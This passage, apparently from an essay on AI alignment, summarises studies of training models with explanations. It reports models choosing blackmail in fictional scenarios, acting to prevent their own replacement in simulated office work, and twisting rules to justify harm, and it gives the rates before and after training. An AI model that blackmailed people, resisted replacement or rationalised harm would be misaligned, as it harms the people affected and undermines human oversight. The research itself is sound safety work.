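There is some evidence that training with reasons carries over to new situations better than training on examples alone. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, in fictional scenarios where it could do something harmful, such as blackmail, to achieve a goal. Training on examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios reduced the rate of harmful choices from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for the behaviour, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model gave users thoughtful advice about their own ethical dilemmas,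 worked just as well, although these conversations were quite unlike the test scenarios. The researchers work at Anthropic, which already favoured this approach, and the examples with reasons may have differed from the others in other ways too.

Reasons can also determine which goal a model learns from ambiguous examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained two copies of a model on documents that gave different reasons for the same preferences about cheese. One set attributed them to a belief in affordable products, and the other to a liking for American culture. Both copies then trained on the same examples, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the first preferred cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The examples fitted both values, just as the cargo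 ship's training fitted both "in distress" and "stopped", so the documents determined which value each model learned.

The same method also reduced harmful behaviour in simulated office work, where a model could try to prevent its own replacement. Explanatory documents and examples together lowered the rate from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another, and neither worked nearly as well alone. But in one model, enough examples with step-by-step reasoning did as well without the documents. Adding more detailed rules to the documents helped too, although explanations were better at stopping models from twisting a rule to justify harm. One model did this 20% of the time with the basic rules, 12% with more detailed rules and 2% with explanations.
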